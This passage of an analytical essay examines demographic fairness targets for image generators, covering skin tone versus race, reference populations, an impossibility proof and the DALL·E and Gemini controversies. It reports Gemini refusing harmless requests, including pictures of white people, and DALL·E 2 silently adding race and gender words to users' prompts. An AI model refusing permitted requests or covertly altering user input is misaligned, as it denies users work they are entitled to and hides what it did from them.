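Some audits count races and others count skin tones, and a model can do well on one count and badly on the other. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured the skin colour of the faces in their collection and found that it did not help separate East Asian from white faces. A set of pictures with equal numbers of white and East Asian people could therefore meet a two-group race target and contain almost nobody with dark skin. Conversely, because skin colour varies widely within groups, pictures of South Asians alone could cover much of the range from light to dark.

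Kärkkäinen and Joo prefer race labels because skin colour is a single dimension and varies with the lighting, even between photographs of the same person. Nizam and Davis prefer skin tone for measuring results, arguing that it is visible in the picture, whereas race is a social category that observers can't reliably read from a face. Both objections are sound, so an auditor has to choose between skin-tone measurements that shift with the lighting and race labels that may be wrong.

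The mismatch between race and skin tone is a practical problem for anyone who wants proportional representation, because labour statistics classify people by race. Nizam and Davis's tool uses those race labels in its prompts ("a doctor who is Asian") but measures skin tone in the resulting images. Since the two "are not in one-to-one correspondence", they calculate the distance from the target only when the user has set the target in skin tones. For targets based on workforce statistics, they report only the direction in which skin tones shifted. A user who asks for doctors in the racial proportions of the US workforce therefore doesn't find out whether the images match those proportions.

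Switching to skin tone doesn't remove the problem of categories either. Nizam and Davis use the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type scale developed by dermatologists, and usually report results in three bins. The newer Monk scale has ten tones. Equal shares on one scale may be unequal on the other because the cut-off points between light and dark differ.

### Matching which population

A proportional target copies the statistics of a real group, called the reference population. For "a CEO", that group could be the heads of Fortune 500 companies (about 10 percent women) or all US chief executives (31 percent). Both groups leave out chief executives outside the US, who are most of the world's total.

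Nizam and Davis's tool lets the user choose between US and worldwide figures, which a language model then supplies. Their example for "a doctor" is 55.2 percent white, 19.7 percent Asian, 5.8 percent Black and the rest "other". These look like US proportions. More than half of the world's people live in Asia, so worldwide figures would almost certainly have a much larger share of Asian doctors and a much smaller share of white ones. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the model's figures may be wrong, and the tool records the model's stated sources and confidence so that users can check them.

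For gender, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, in *The Digital Mirror*, used Finnish workforce statistics to test DALL·E 3 and a rival generator, Ideogram, in the spring of 2024. They sorted occupations into five bands by the share of women in the Finnish workforce and generated four pictures per occupation with each tool:

| Women in the Finnish workforce | Women, Ideogram | Women, DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
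| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60–90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40–60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10–40% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram's averages fell inside every band, but this is a weaker result than it sounds, because an average of 48 percent could also come from showing about half the occupations in the band as all female and the rest as all male. The result is also about Finland. Leppälampi and colleagues expect it to carry over to other countries because Finland uses an international classification of occupations. But a shared classification only ensures that "dentist" means the same job everywhere, and dentists may be mostly women in one country and mostly men in another. Elsewhere in the paper they concede that some occupations would fall into different bands in other countries.

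The period a prompt refers to also matters. Six women programmed ENIAC, an early American computer, so Jung and colleagues argue that "a computer programmer for the ENIAC" should show only women. They scored pictures for this prompt against an even split and against the top 100 Google Images results, which mostly showed women. Fair Diffusion was 0.03 from the even split but 0.32 from the search results. Ordinary Stable Diffusion was further from both, at 0.40 and 0.69. The search results are an unreliable substitute for the historical record, though. Fair Diffusion showed about half women, so it would have been at least about 0.5 from an all-women reference. Its distance from the search results was only 0.32, so they must have included a good number of men.

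Images of a present-day job could reflect everyone in the occupation or only the people now entering it. Suppose women are 40 percent of a country's dentists but 50 percent of its new ones, and newcomers replace 3 percent of all dentists each year. If the dentists who leave have the same gender mix as the profession, women will be only about 43 percent of the profession ten years later. Someone who prompts a model for "a dentist" might want a picture for a leaflet about today's clinics, which should probably reflect the workforce, or for a careers brochure, which might better reflect the newcomers.

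Philosophers call this the reference class problem. If probabilities are frequencies, a probability always belongs to some series of similar cases (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But a person belongs to many series at once. A man may be a smoker, a runner and a Finn, and each group has its own life expectancy. Hájek (2023) uses his own longevity as an example in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*. Intuitively, all the relevant evidence should determine the right class, but it is hard to say which evidence is relevant without already relying on probabilities.

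The problem is worse in one respect for generated people. A doctor can narrow the class by collecting more facts about a real patient, but the dentist in a generated picture has no nationality or date of birth to discover. Any further evidence has to come from the user, such as where they live or what they want the picture for.

The language of a prompt is only a rough clue to which country's workforce is relevant. A request in Finnish probably comes from Finland, but people speak Spanish in some twenty countries with different workforces. Current models do respond to language, but not in a way that obviously tracks the workforce. The Technical University of Munich's *Strength of gender biases in AI images varies across languages* (2025) describes a test of image generators in nine languages. Switching from French to Spanish prompts substantially increased gender bias, although both languages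 have masculine and feminine job titles, and the researchers found no clear link between bias and grammar in general. Gender-neutral wording, including the German form with an asterisk, reduced the stereotypes only slightly and made the pictures fit the prompt less well.

### One screen, one user or everyone

A single picture has no distribution, and the grid of four that many tools show is barely enough to have one. If a model draws each picture independently, the chances for a grid depend on the long-run share of men as follows:

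| Men in the long run | All four men | All four the same gender | Two men and two women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 69% | 22.7% | 23.6% | 27.5% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 4.9% |

Even when a model meets a target of half men and half women exactly, one four-image grid in eight shows only men or only women, and most grids are uneven. If the target is 69 percent men, the share among all US chief executives, nearly a quarter of users would see four men and might reasonably suspect a bias that the model doesn't have. At 90 percent, about two thirds would see four men.

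A developer could avoid this by making every grid fair. For equal shares of men and women, each grid would show two of each. Proportional shares can be impossible to match, because four pictures can contain 0 or 25 percent women but not 10 percent. If the developer rounds every grid to the nearest possible share, which is 0, nobody ever sees a female head of a Fortune 500 company, the same result as under the typical-case target. To get 10 percent overall, four grids in ten would have to include one woman and the other six none, so most users would still see only men.

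Counting images per user would let the balance build up over time. Someone who received four images of men on Monday could get more images of women on Tuesday. The product would have to store a record of what it has shown each person, and the method doesn't help people who ask only once.

Cheng and colleagues count pictures across all users, treating a service's output as one endless sequence ordered by time. Their fairness is "conditional" because each rule applies only to one kind of picture, such as pictures of successful business leaders. Every group has to reappear within a set number of pictures of that kind. Software keeps a countdown for each group and resets it whenever the group appears. When the deadlines get close, the software adds an instruction to the next suitable prompt. It doesn't change prompts that already name the trait.

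In Cheng and colleagues' example, each of four demographic groups has to reappear within 50 pictures. The model produces 47 Asian business leaders in a row before the software steps in and requests a white one and then a Latino one. The software steps in late by design, since the researchers want to interfere as little as possible. But this makes the guarantee very loose, because one group can make up 47 of every 50 pictures, or 94 percent. Only the shortest possible deadline, which equals the number of groups, forces equal shares, because the groups then have to take turns.

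Without any such software, ChatGPT with DALL·E 3 would have met a deadline of about 5 pictures for the gender of successful business leaders. For poor people, the deadline would have had to be 13 to 20 pictures, because women appeared much less often.

Counting across all users also means that the system adds the extra instruction to whichever prompt arrives when a deadline is near, so one person's picture depends on what strangers asked for just before. One user could get only men and another only women, and the sequence as a whole would still look balanced. That may be good enough for someone worried about the total stock of pictures on the internet, but a user who wants to see people like herself has little reason to care about the total.

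Pooling results across prompts, like pooling across users, can hide large differences. Of the 291 usable pictures from Ideogram, 153 (52.6 percent) showed women, which Leppälampi and colleagues describe as representing both genders fairly. But they had picked similar numbers of occupations from each of their five bands. Any model that copied the gender split of each job in the Finnish workforce would therefore have come out near 50 percent overall, with women in almost every picture of the most female jobs and in almost none of the most male ones.

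## Why one set of outputs cannot match two different targets

Step 3 of the argument against debiasing was that no set of outputs can meet all the competing standards. For any two targets, simple arithmetic shows when one set can match both.

### The proof

The proof uses total variation distance to measure how far a model's output distribution is from a target. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share in the two distributions. With two groups, it equals the difference in either group's share, so a model whose outputs show 70 percent men is 20 percentage points from a target of 50 percent.

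Call the two targets A and B and the output distribution P. For any group i, going from A's share to B's share by way of P's can't be shorter than going directly:

|A_i − B_i| ≤ |A_i − P_i| + |P_i − B_i|

Adding this up over all groups and halving both sides gives the triangle inequality for whole distributions, where d is the total variation distance:

d(A, B) ≤ d(A, P) + d(P, B)

Suppose supporters of target A accept any output distribution within a distance s of A, and supporters of target B accept any within a distance t of B. If a distribution P satisfied both groups, its distances to the two targets would add up to at most s + t. By the triangle inequality, that sum is at least the distance between A and B. So if s + t is less than the distance between the targets, no output distribution satisfies both groups.

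For the heads of the largest US companies, the proportional target is about 90 percent men and the equal target is 50 percent, so the targets are 40 points apart. With tolerances of 5 points, one camp accepts 85 to 95 percent men and the other 45 to 55 percent, and no number is in both ranges. The midpoint of 70 percent misses each target by 20 points:

| Men in the pictures | Points from 90% | Points from 50% | Sum |
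|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| 90% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 70% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 40% | 50 | 10 | 60 |

When the outputs fall between the two targets, their distances from the targets always add up to 40, so a compromise that reduces the error for one camp increases it by the same amount for the other. Moving the outputs further beyond either target increases both distances, so both camps can agree that this is worse.

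A single distribution can satisfy both camps if their tolerances add up to at least the distance between their targets. For example, 69 percent of all US chief executives are men, so a target matching that share is only 19 points from a target of 50 percent. If each camp tolerates a deviation of 10 points, both could accept 60 percent men.

Researchers tend to use tighter tolerances than that. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Fair Diffusion, counts an occupation as fair if women are 46 to 54 percent of the people shown. An early audit used a margin of five percentage points around US workforce figures. One set of pictures can pass both tests only if the real workforce is between 41 and 59 percent men. US scientists are within that range, at 52 percent. Dentists are just outside it, at 60 percent, and pilots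 are far outside it, at 91 percent. Step 3 is therefore true of many jobs but not all.

The proof works for any number of groups. For example, Nizam and Davis divide doctors into four groups, with white doctors making up 55.2 percent. The four shares differ from equal shares by 30.2, 5.3, 19.2 and 5.7 points. Half the sum is 30.2 points, which is the distance between the two distributions. The Intermediate setting in Nizam and Davis's tool averages the two, so for doctors it would be 15.1 points from each.

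The scoring formula squares the errors, which makes a compromise between the two targets look better. In the CEO example, a set of pictures that matches one target scores 0.32 against the other, while a set with 70 percent men scores 0.08 against each, so the total error falls from 0.32 to 0.16. Squaring is a reasonable choice for anyone who thinks one large miss is worse than two small ones, but no set of pictures can score perfectly against both targets.

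When there are more than two camps, every pair may be able to agree on a set of outputs even if the whole group can't. For example, three camps might want outputs showing only light, only medium and only dark skin, with each tolerating a miss of 50 percentage points. Any two can accept a half-and-half split, but no set of outputs satisfies all three, because even an equal three-way split leaves each camp 67 points from its target.

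### What the proof takes for granted

The proof applies to a single prompt. People who disagree about "a CEO" may agree that "the head of a Fortune 500 company in 2024" should follow the statistics and that "a clever person" should not favour any group, and a model can satisfy them on both prompts. The proof does not cover performance parity, which does not specify what share of images each group should have.

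This impossibility also depends on the targets and tolerances staying fixed. Someone who first insists on 50 percent may later accept 65 as close enough if that would end the disagreement, and no theorem rules that out. We would need surveys to learn whether people would accept a miss of 5 points or 25.

Lastly, everyone has to be judging the same distribution. Small samples can break this condition by accident. Suppose a model shows 70 percent men, and two auditors, whose targets are 90 and 50 percent men, each draw ten pictures. The first has a 12 percent chance of seeing exactly nine men and the second a 10 percent chance of seeing exactly five, so each could wrongly conclude that the model meets their target. A developer could also break the condition on purpose by giving different users different distributions.

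### The better-known impossibility result

Research on algorithmic fairness has a well-known impossibility result about risk scores, which arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high risk almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants labelled high risk were about equally likely to reoffend.

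As Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed, both claims were correct, and the second helps explain the first. Her argument rests on four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate: the share of people who reoffend
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk
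- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders labelled low risk

By definition, they satisfy this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Florida data, p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If PPV were 65 percent and FNR were 35 percent in both groups, the equation would give a false positive rate of 36 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. Equalising the false positive rates would require PPV or FNR to differ between the groups.

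*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. It requires calibration, so that, for example, 30 percent of the people in each group who get a score of 30 percent reoffend. It also requires that the average score among reoffenders be the same in both groups, and that the average among non-reoffenders be the same in both groups.

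These conditions generally clash when two groups have different base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its reoffenders, and x that of its non-reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which gives p = x/(1 − y + x). If both groups have the same x and y, they must therefore have the same p. The only exception is when the scores predict everyone perfectly, so that x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

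The result for pictures is much simpler. Calibration and equal error rates all sound like ways of asking that scores work equally well for everyone, so it takes a theorem to reveal the conflict. With pictures, the conflict is obvious because one set of outputs cannot match both a 90 percent target and a 50 percent target. The triangle inequality adds only the exact amount of tolerance needed for one set to satisfy both.

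More accurate predictions could in principle reconcile the criteria for risk scores, but a better image generator would only match its chosen target more closely, which would not satisfy people who think that target is wrong. Equal base rates help in both cases. If women held half of all chief executive jobs, the proportional and equal targets would be the same.

The stakes also differ. A false positive in a defendant's risk score may put a real person in jail, while no real person is misjudged when a model generates a male chief executive. The dispute over risk scores is also about the single score each defendant gets, whereas an image generator can show different things to different people.

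Kleinberg and colleagues reach a conclusion much like step 4 of the argument, that outside the special cases any risk score is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". They say they are not recommending how to handle conflicts between definitions, and their theorem does not imply the claim in step 5 that nobody can judge a risk score until people agree on one definition.

### Assumptions behind the choice of a standard

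If the conflict comes from a disagreement about facts, research could settle it. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that rival fairness criteria rest on different assumptions about the world. Their example is a college that wants to admit applicants with potential but can't observe potential directly, so it relies on measurements such as test scores.

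They describe two assumptions the college might make, which *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) restates more simply. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements accurately reflect the hidden quality. The second, "we're all equal", is that every group has the same distribution of the hidden quality, so any gap in the scores comes from faulty measurement.

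The first assumption justifies treating applicants with similar scores alike, while the second justifies treating the groups alike, for instance by admitting the same proportion of each. Friedler and colleagues prove that each procedure achieves its intended kind of fairness under its own assumption. Under the wrong assumption, it can do harm. If the groups really differ in the relevant quality, treating them alike is unfair to the better-prepared group. The college can't check which assumption is right because it can't observe that quality directly.

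These assumptions have a rough counterpart in the dispute over pictures. Someone who thinks the share of women among chief executives reflects how many women are suited to the job and want it may be comfortable with images that copy that share, while someone who thinks it mostly reflects exclusion may prefer an even split.

But people's beliefs about the cause of a disparity determine which target they favour much less than in admissions. A person can believe that boards have discriminated against women for decades and still want pictures of chief executives to reflect the actual share of women. Another can believe that men and women differ in how much they want the job and still favour equal shares, so that no user feels left out. Even a complete explanation of why so few women run large companies would therefore not settle which target to use. Friedler and colleagues similarly note that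 a college may adopt "we're all equal" as a policy without believing it as a fact.

### Green's objection to the framing

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) accepts the mathematics of the risk-score result but thinks people draw far too much from it. Strictly, he writes, it is impossible to satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society. People see this as a limit on fairness itself only if they treat the inequality and the consequences of each decision as fixed.

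His best example is a perfect risk score. It would make no errors, so it would satisfy all the competing definitions, but that would not make the outcome just. Courts that used it would still jail a larger share of Black defendants before trial, because past and present discrimination has left Black Americans in conditions that raise the risk of crime.

Green's "relational response" is to reduce the disparity before the decision, for example by improving the schools that Black students attend, so that colleges face less of a dilemma between uniform standards and affirmative action. Green's "structural response" is to lower the stakes of the decision, for example by creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

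The relational response would work for pictures, given enough time, because the proportional target moves closer to the equal one as more women become chief executives. If women's share of these jobs at the largest companies rose from 10 to 41 percent, the targets would be 9 points apart, and one set of outputs could just meet both within the published tolerances of 4 and 5 points. But a company that releases an image model next month has to choose how often its pictures of chief executives show women before the targets are that close.

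Lowering the stakes is more practical. A product could make it easy to ask for a picture of someone else, or caption a set of pictures with the statistics so that nobody mistakes the set for a representative sample. Either measure might make people more tolerant of outputs that don't match their target, and that tolerance is the part of the inequality that a designer can influence.

Green argues persuasively that matching a distribution is not the same as achieving justice, but his argument does not provide a way around the proof. He also doesn't offer a rival target. By "substantive equality" he means the removal of social hierarchies, and he says he does not want to turn it into a formula.

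### A different mix for each user

The more direct solution is to give different users different distributions. If one user asks for 90 percent men and another asks for 50 percent, each can get the requested share. Several research teams have built tools that take a target as an input.

In Friedrich and colleagues' Fair Diffusion, a lookup table matches words such as "firefighter" to instructions. For each picture, the software randomly steers the denoising either towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. The user sets the odds, which can be 50/50, 70/30 or based on the employment statistics of the user's country.

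The main test used even odds on 150 occupations. Stable Diffusion had leaned towards women in 64 of them and towards men in 86. With Fair Diffusion, the median of each of these two groups fell between 46 and 54 percent women, although some individual occupations stayed outside that range. "Dishwasher" was among the worst because the model often drew the appliance instead of a person.

Shen and colleagues build the target into the model's weights instead. During training, the model generates a batch of pictures and a classifier estimates the gender, race or age of each face. The software then assigns each picture to a group so that the batch matches the target distribution with as few changes as possible. If eight of ten pictures show men and the target is an even split, it reassigns roughly three of the men, preferably those the classifier is least sure about. The distributional alignment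 loss penalises the model for each picture that differs from its assigned group, and a second penalty discourages other changes to the picture.

This reduced the average gap between men's and women's shares from 67 points to 23. The typical occupation was therefore still 11 or 12 points from equality, with about 61 percent of one gender and 39 percent of the other. For age, the average was almost exactly on target, but individual occupations varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The larger drawback is that everyone who uses a given version of the weights shares its target, and a user who wants a different target needs a separately trained add-on.

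*FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) offers a more adjustable approach. A language model lists the traits the prompt leaves open, and the software picks a value for each at random and adds it to the prompt. When the odds come from employment statistics, the chance of picking group i is proportional to r_i^(1/T), where r_i is the group's share of the workforce and T is a setting called the temperature.

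At T = 1 the pictures match the workforce's shares of men and women, and as T grows they approach equal shares. If the workforce is 90 percent men and 10 percent women, T = 2 reduces the odds from 9:1 to 3:1, or 75 percent men. Values of T close to 0 produce almost only men, which is the typical-case target. No positive value of T gives women a majority, so changing T cannot meet the corrective target.

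Sakurai and Sato tested only equal shares as a target, using Stable Diffusion 3.5. Twenty people rated the diversity of pictures of occupations at 2.8 out of 5 without the tool and 3.9 when the tool used traits listed by GPT-4o. Their rating for how well the pictures followed the prompt fell slightly, from 4.1 to 3.8. Without the tool, an automatic comparison with reference pictures matched 86 percent of the chief executives to white men. With it, no combination of ethnicity and gender made up more than about 15 percent.

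The results depended heavily on the choice of language model. When DeepSeek-V3 listed the traits, it gave only one gender for 35 of 131 occupations, and the resulting pictures of nurses included hardly any men.

Nizam and Davis compared their prompt-rewriting tool, from April 2026, with Fair Diffusion. Here are the average errors for jobs of different status, where 0 would mean equal shares of light, medium and dark skin:

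| Occupations | No intervention | Fair Diffusion | Nizam and Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High status | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Moderate status | 0.122 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Low status | 0.087 | 0.170 | 0.039 |

The overall average fell from 0.129 to 0.030, roughly the score of a split of 47, 27 and 26 percent. Errors also fell on three other models, including DALL·E 2. Fair Diffusion did better on moderate-status jobs but made low-status ones worse, because the model already showed people in those jobs with darker skin and the steering pushed further in that direction. Two older methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, averaged 0.378 and 0.335, both worse than no intervention. According to Nizam and Davis, this is because captions seldom mention light skin, so asking for it has little effect, while asking for dark skin has a strong effect.

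Setting a target for one trait can also change the balance of another. *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lets the user of DALL·E 3 specify how many pictures should show each group. The software tracks the count and tells the model to stop showing a group once its quota is full. When the researchers balanced race, the gender balance improved but skin tones became less diverse.

These tools come closer to a requested mix than an unmodified model does, though several would often miss it by more than 5 points. Engineering can probably solve that problem, but the harder ones come from how people would use the tools.

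### People who never choose

A tool that accepts a target needs a default for when the user doesn't supply one. Nizam and Davis's default was worldwide statistics where the language model could find them. Somebody has to fill in Fair Diffusion's table. Leaving the image model alone is also a default, since it gives people whatever mix the training produced.

Everyone who keeps the default gets the same distribution, so the proof applies to them. Suppose half of a product's users want 90 percent of the pictures to show men, the other half want 50 percent, and the default is 50 percent. If one in ten of the dissatisfied users changes the default, 45 percent of all users still get a share of men 40 percentage points below what they want.

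The one-in-ten figure is invented, and Nizam and Davis leave how people set targets in practice to future research. But most people leave most software settings alone, and few users would think to look for this one. People who disagree about what the model should show would then argue about the default, with nearly as much at stake. A company could instead make every user choose before the first picture, but many would have no opinion and would click the first option.

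### The burden on users

Choosing also takes work, which falls on the people whom the default serves badly. In *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, de Groote and Riccio watched ten artists try to generate the people they had in mind with Stable Diffusion 3. The artists thought aloud as they worked and could generate up to ten pictures each.

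When artists tried to fix one stereotype, they often got another. One asked for a female AI researcher, and the model kept generating polished young white women. When she added "Japanese" to her prompt, the bright office turned dark, which she took as a stereotype about overwork. Another artist asked for a tired café owner. She got a smiling, posed woman when she specified "blonde" and an unsmiling woman at work when she specified "Gambian". A third asked for gay men with ordinary bodies and kept getting muscular or half-naked men.

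de Groote and Riccio had asked the artists to pick subjects that they expected the model to get wrong, so the study can't show how common such trouble is. A setting for the target would also take less effort than rewording a prompt ten times. It would not have helped these artists much, however, because most of their complaints were about how the model portrayed a group and not how often. Users who are content with the default have none of this work to do, so a policy of letting everybody choose is less neutral than it sounds.

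### Targets that nobody should get

A tool that can produce equal shares of each group can also produce pictures of only one group. Nizam and Davis tested an extreme target for high-status jobs, in which 80 percent of the requests were for Black people, and 86 percent of the resulting pictures showed people with dark skin. This was a stress test, but they acknowledge that people could use the same mechanism to exclude groups. Friedrich and colleagues also warn that a malicious user could amplify a bias.

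This objection is weaker than it looks for ordinary requests, because anyone can already type "a white male CEO" a hundred times. The new risk is that the exclusion moves from the prompt to a setting that nobody else sees. An advertising agency could set the share of dark-skinned people to zero once, and its designers would never have to type anything objectionable. Recording the declared target with the pictures, as Nizam and Davis do, would at least leave evidence.

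A developer could forbid some targets, but then it needs a standard for deciding which ones. Even a moderate-sounding rule, such as requiring each gender to appear in at least 30 percent of the pictures, would forbid matching the actual gender split among Fortune 500 chief executives. Even permissive designers reject some targets. Nizam and Davis, for example, declined to use arrest records as a target for "a person suspected of a crime".

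### Pictures that other people see

Letting each user set their own mix of pictures resolves the disagreement only if people care just about the pictures on their own screen. Many pictures are also seen by others. Bonna and colleagues designed their tool for a newsroom editor choosing illustrations, who sets the mix for every reader of the newspaper. Readers with a different target must still share a distribution they didn't choose.

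The same happens with the total stock of pictures, even when each user gets pictures that exactly match their own target. If half of all pictures follow the 90 percent target and half follow the 50 percent target, the stock as a whole is 70 percent men, which is 20 points from both targets.

That mismatch doesn't matter to a user who only wants to see people like herself, but it does matter to people who favour a target because of what the public learns from pictures. They care about all the pictures the public sees, and the proof applies to that combined set just as it did to the single model's outputs.

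## Diversity against accuracy in DALL·E 2, Gemini and US federal rules

Step 4 of the argument against debiasing is the prediction that every intervention will draw criticism because people's standards conflict. OpenAI's changes to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 and Google's tuning of Gemini all drew criticism. But this supports the argument only if some critics wanted a different mix of people from the one the developer was aiming for. If all the critics complained only that the developer had missed its own aim, better engineering would have satisfied them, and conflicting standards would explain little of the criticism.

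### The words OpenAI added to DALL·E 2

When OpenAI gave a limited number of people access to DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it also published a list of the model's risks. America's Black Holocaust Museum's *No quick fix* recounts that OpenAI's own examples of skewed results included the prompts "a builder", which produced only men, and "a flight attendant", which produced only women. Early users soon reported biased pictures too.

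In July OpenAI announced a remedy in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In internal tests, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not report the original share of users who said this. It can have been at most 8.3 percent, since twelve times that is 100 percent, but the new share could have been anything up to 100 percent.

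The announcement didn't explain the technique, but users worked out that OpenAI was adding words to the end of some prompts, because those words appeared in the images. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and DALL·E 2 produced people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022).

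A spokesperson then told New Scientist that the system added a race and a gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". The target is therefore proportional to the world's population, whatever the job. It gives men and women roughly equal shares. It would also make most pictured firefighters Asian, which would not happen if the target were based on US workforce figures or equal shares among racial groups.

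Critics objected to things other than those weights. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute criticised the secrecy. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without changing the culture behind the training data. The Daily Beast's *Image generators like DALL-E are mimicking our worst biases* also blamed the training data.

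Users on OpenAI's forum were angry that the company changed their prompts without consent. In the thread *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse*, one called this "quite immoral". Another linked to pictures for "Mario as a real Italian man" in which the system had apparently changed the ethnicity. That would have been a malfunction, since OpenAI intended to leave such prompts alone, and a third post called it a bad example. The user who shared the link also partly defended the changes, drawing on experience of making storyboards, and suggested that the aim was perhaps "no default ethnicity". But they still expected most people to care more about consent than about representation.

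Offert and Phan made the most radical criticism. They grant that the pictures improved, with gender and race more equally distributed. But they argue that the original model had made no statistical error, since it accurately reproduced the whiteness that dominates Western visual culture. In their view, adding words to prompts hid this instead of confronting it. They write that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user", and they regard the change as a way of carrying on business as usual.

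### DALL·E 3 and a target that matches no population

When OpenAI tested an early version of DALL·E 3 in 2023, the people in images trial users generated were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to vague prompts, especially prompts for groups. This time the company didn't claim to reflect the world's population. It conceded that the mix might not match the demographics of any specific culture or region, and that rewriting could change what a prompt meant. Early versions had sometimes added people to scenes that had none.

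OpenAI knowingly released a version that fell well short of the behaviour it intended. It had scored several combinations of instructions and rewriting models on how closely they followed that behaviour. The untuned system scored 60.8, the best combination 77.1 and the released one 64.0. The extra rewriting step would have made the product slower and more complex, so OpenAI chose a version with about a fifth of the best combination's improvement.

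Outside testers found both under-correction and possible over-correction. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* found that the phrase "a group of" seemed to trigger the diversity wording, while "rich people" got none of it, and that people of Asian ancestry were scarce even in the varied groups. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that women made up 76 percent of DALL·E's images for "a scientist", against 0, 4 and 32 percent for three other models. The paper puts the real share at about 30 percent and raises the question of whether DALL·E was "over-correcting". DALL·E's share was about 46 percentage points above that figure and 26 above an even split, so it would satisfy only someone who wanted women over-represented as a corrective.

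Newer models still seem to treat groups differently from individuals. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) compared pictures of one software worker with pictures of several, using GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. Both models balanced the genders better in groups, where GPT Image 2 showed no significant bias towards men and Imagen 4 showed only a modest one. Most groups also had a mixture of skin tones. The developers may still be deliberately varying the people in groups, but stock photographs of mixed teams in the training data could produce the same result.

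OpenAI's recent documentation doesn't make clear which it is. The 2026 *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes safety layers that screen the request, any uploaded pictures and the finished image. These layers can block content but don't determine which people an image shows. According to OpenAI, the safety system described in the September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has the same foundations, plus safeguards for new risks.

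### Gemini's soldiers and popes

Google launched an image generator in its Gemini app in early February 2024. Within about three weeks, users had posted many of its mistakes on social media. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* lists Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Gemini also often refused requests for pictures of white people. Conservative commentators and others accused Google of anti-white bias, and the company stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable".

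In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation of two failures. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning did not account for "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

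The post also defends part of the policy. Raghavan argues that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity, particularly since Gemini's users come from all over the world. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. The post doesn't define "a range" of people, which could mean equal shares of each ethnicity, shares that match the world's population, or only that the people aren't all alike. This vagueness makes the goal easier to accept than any exact target, but also harder to test.

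By this account, both the soldiers and the refusals were failures to do what Google wanted. Raghavan kept defending variety, which he could have stopped doing if he only wanted the row to end. That gives some reason to believe the account, though a sceptic could fairly say that any company would rather admit to a bug than to a bad idea.

### Prompts that settle who should appear

Gemini's worst pictures came from prompts that determine a trait of the people shown, whether or not they name it. A prompt can do this by naming the trait, as in "a Black teacher", or by referring to historical people. "The Founding Fathers" contains no racial term, but the men it refers to were white. A place can at least narrow the trait, as in "a village wedding in Nigeria". Software that looks only for words like "Black" or "woman" will treat the historical prompt as underspecified and wrongly add variety.

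Some products even add a location that the prompt didn't specify. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* reports that when someone using a Pakistani phone number asked Meta's Emu model for a politician, 86 percent of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag.

Much of the disagreement about targets disappears when a prompt names a historical group whose makeup is known. For the Founding Fathers, the proportional and typical-case targets both require showing only white men. The argument for equal shares doesn't apply, because it assumes the prompt leaves race and gender open. Someone with a corrective target might still want more variety, but it is hard to see who would benefit from over-representing Black people among Nazi soldiers. People who disagree completely about how to depict "a CEO" could therefore all object to Gemini's racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

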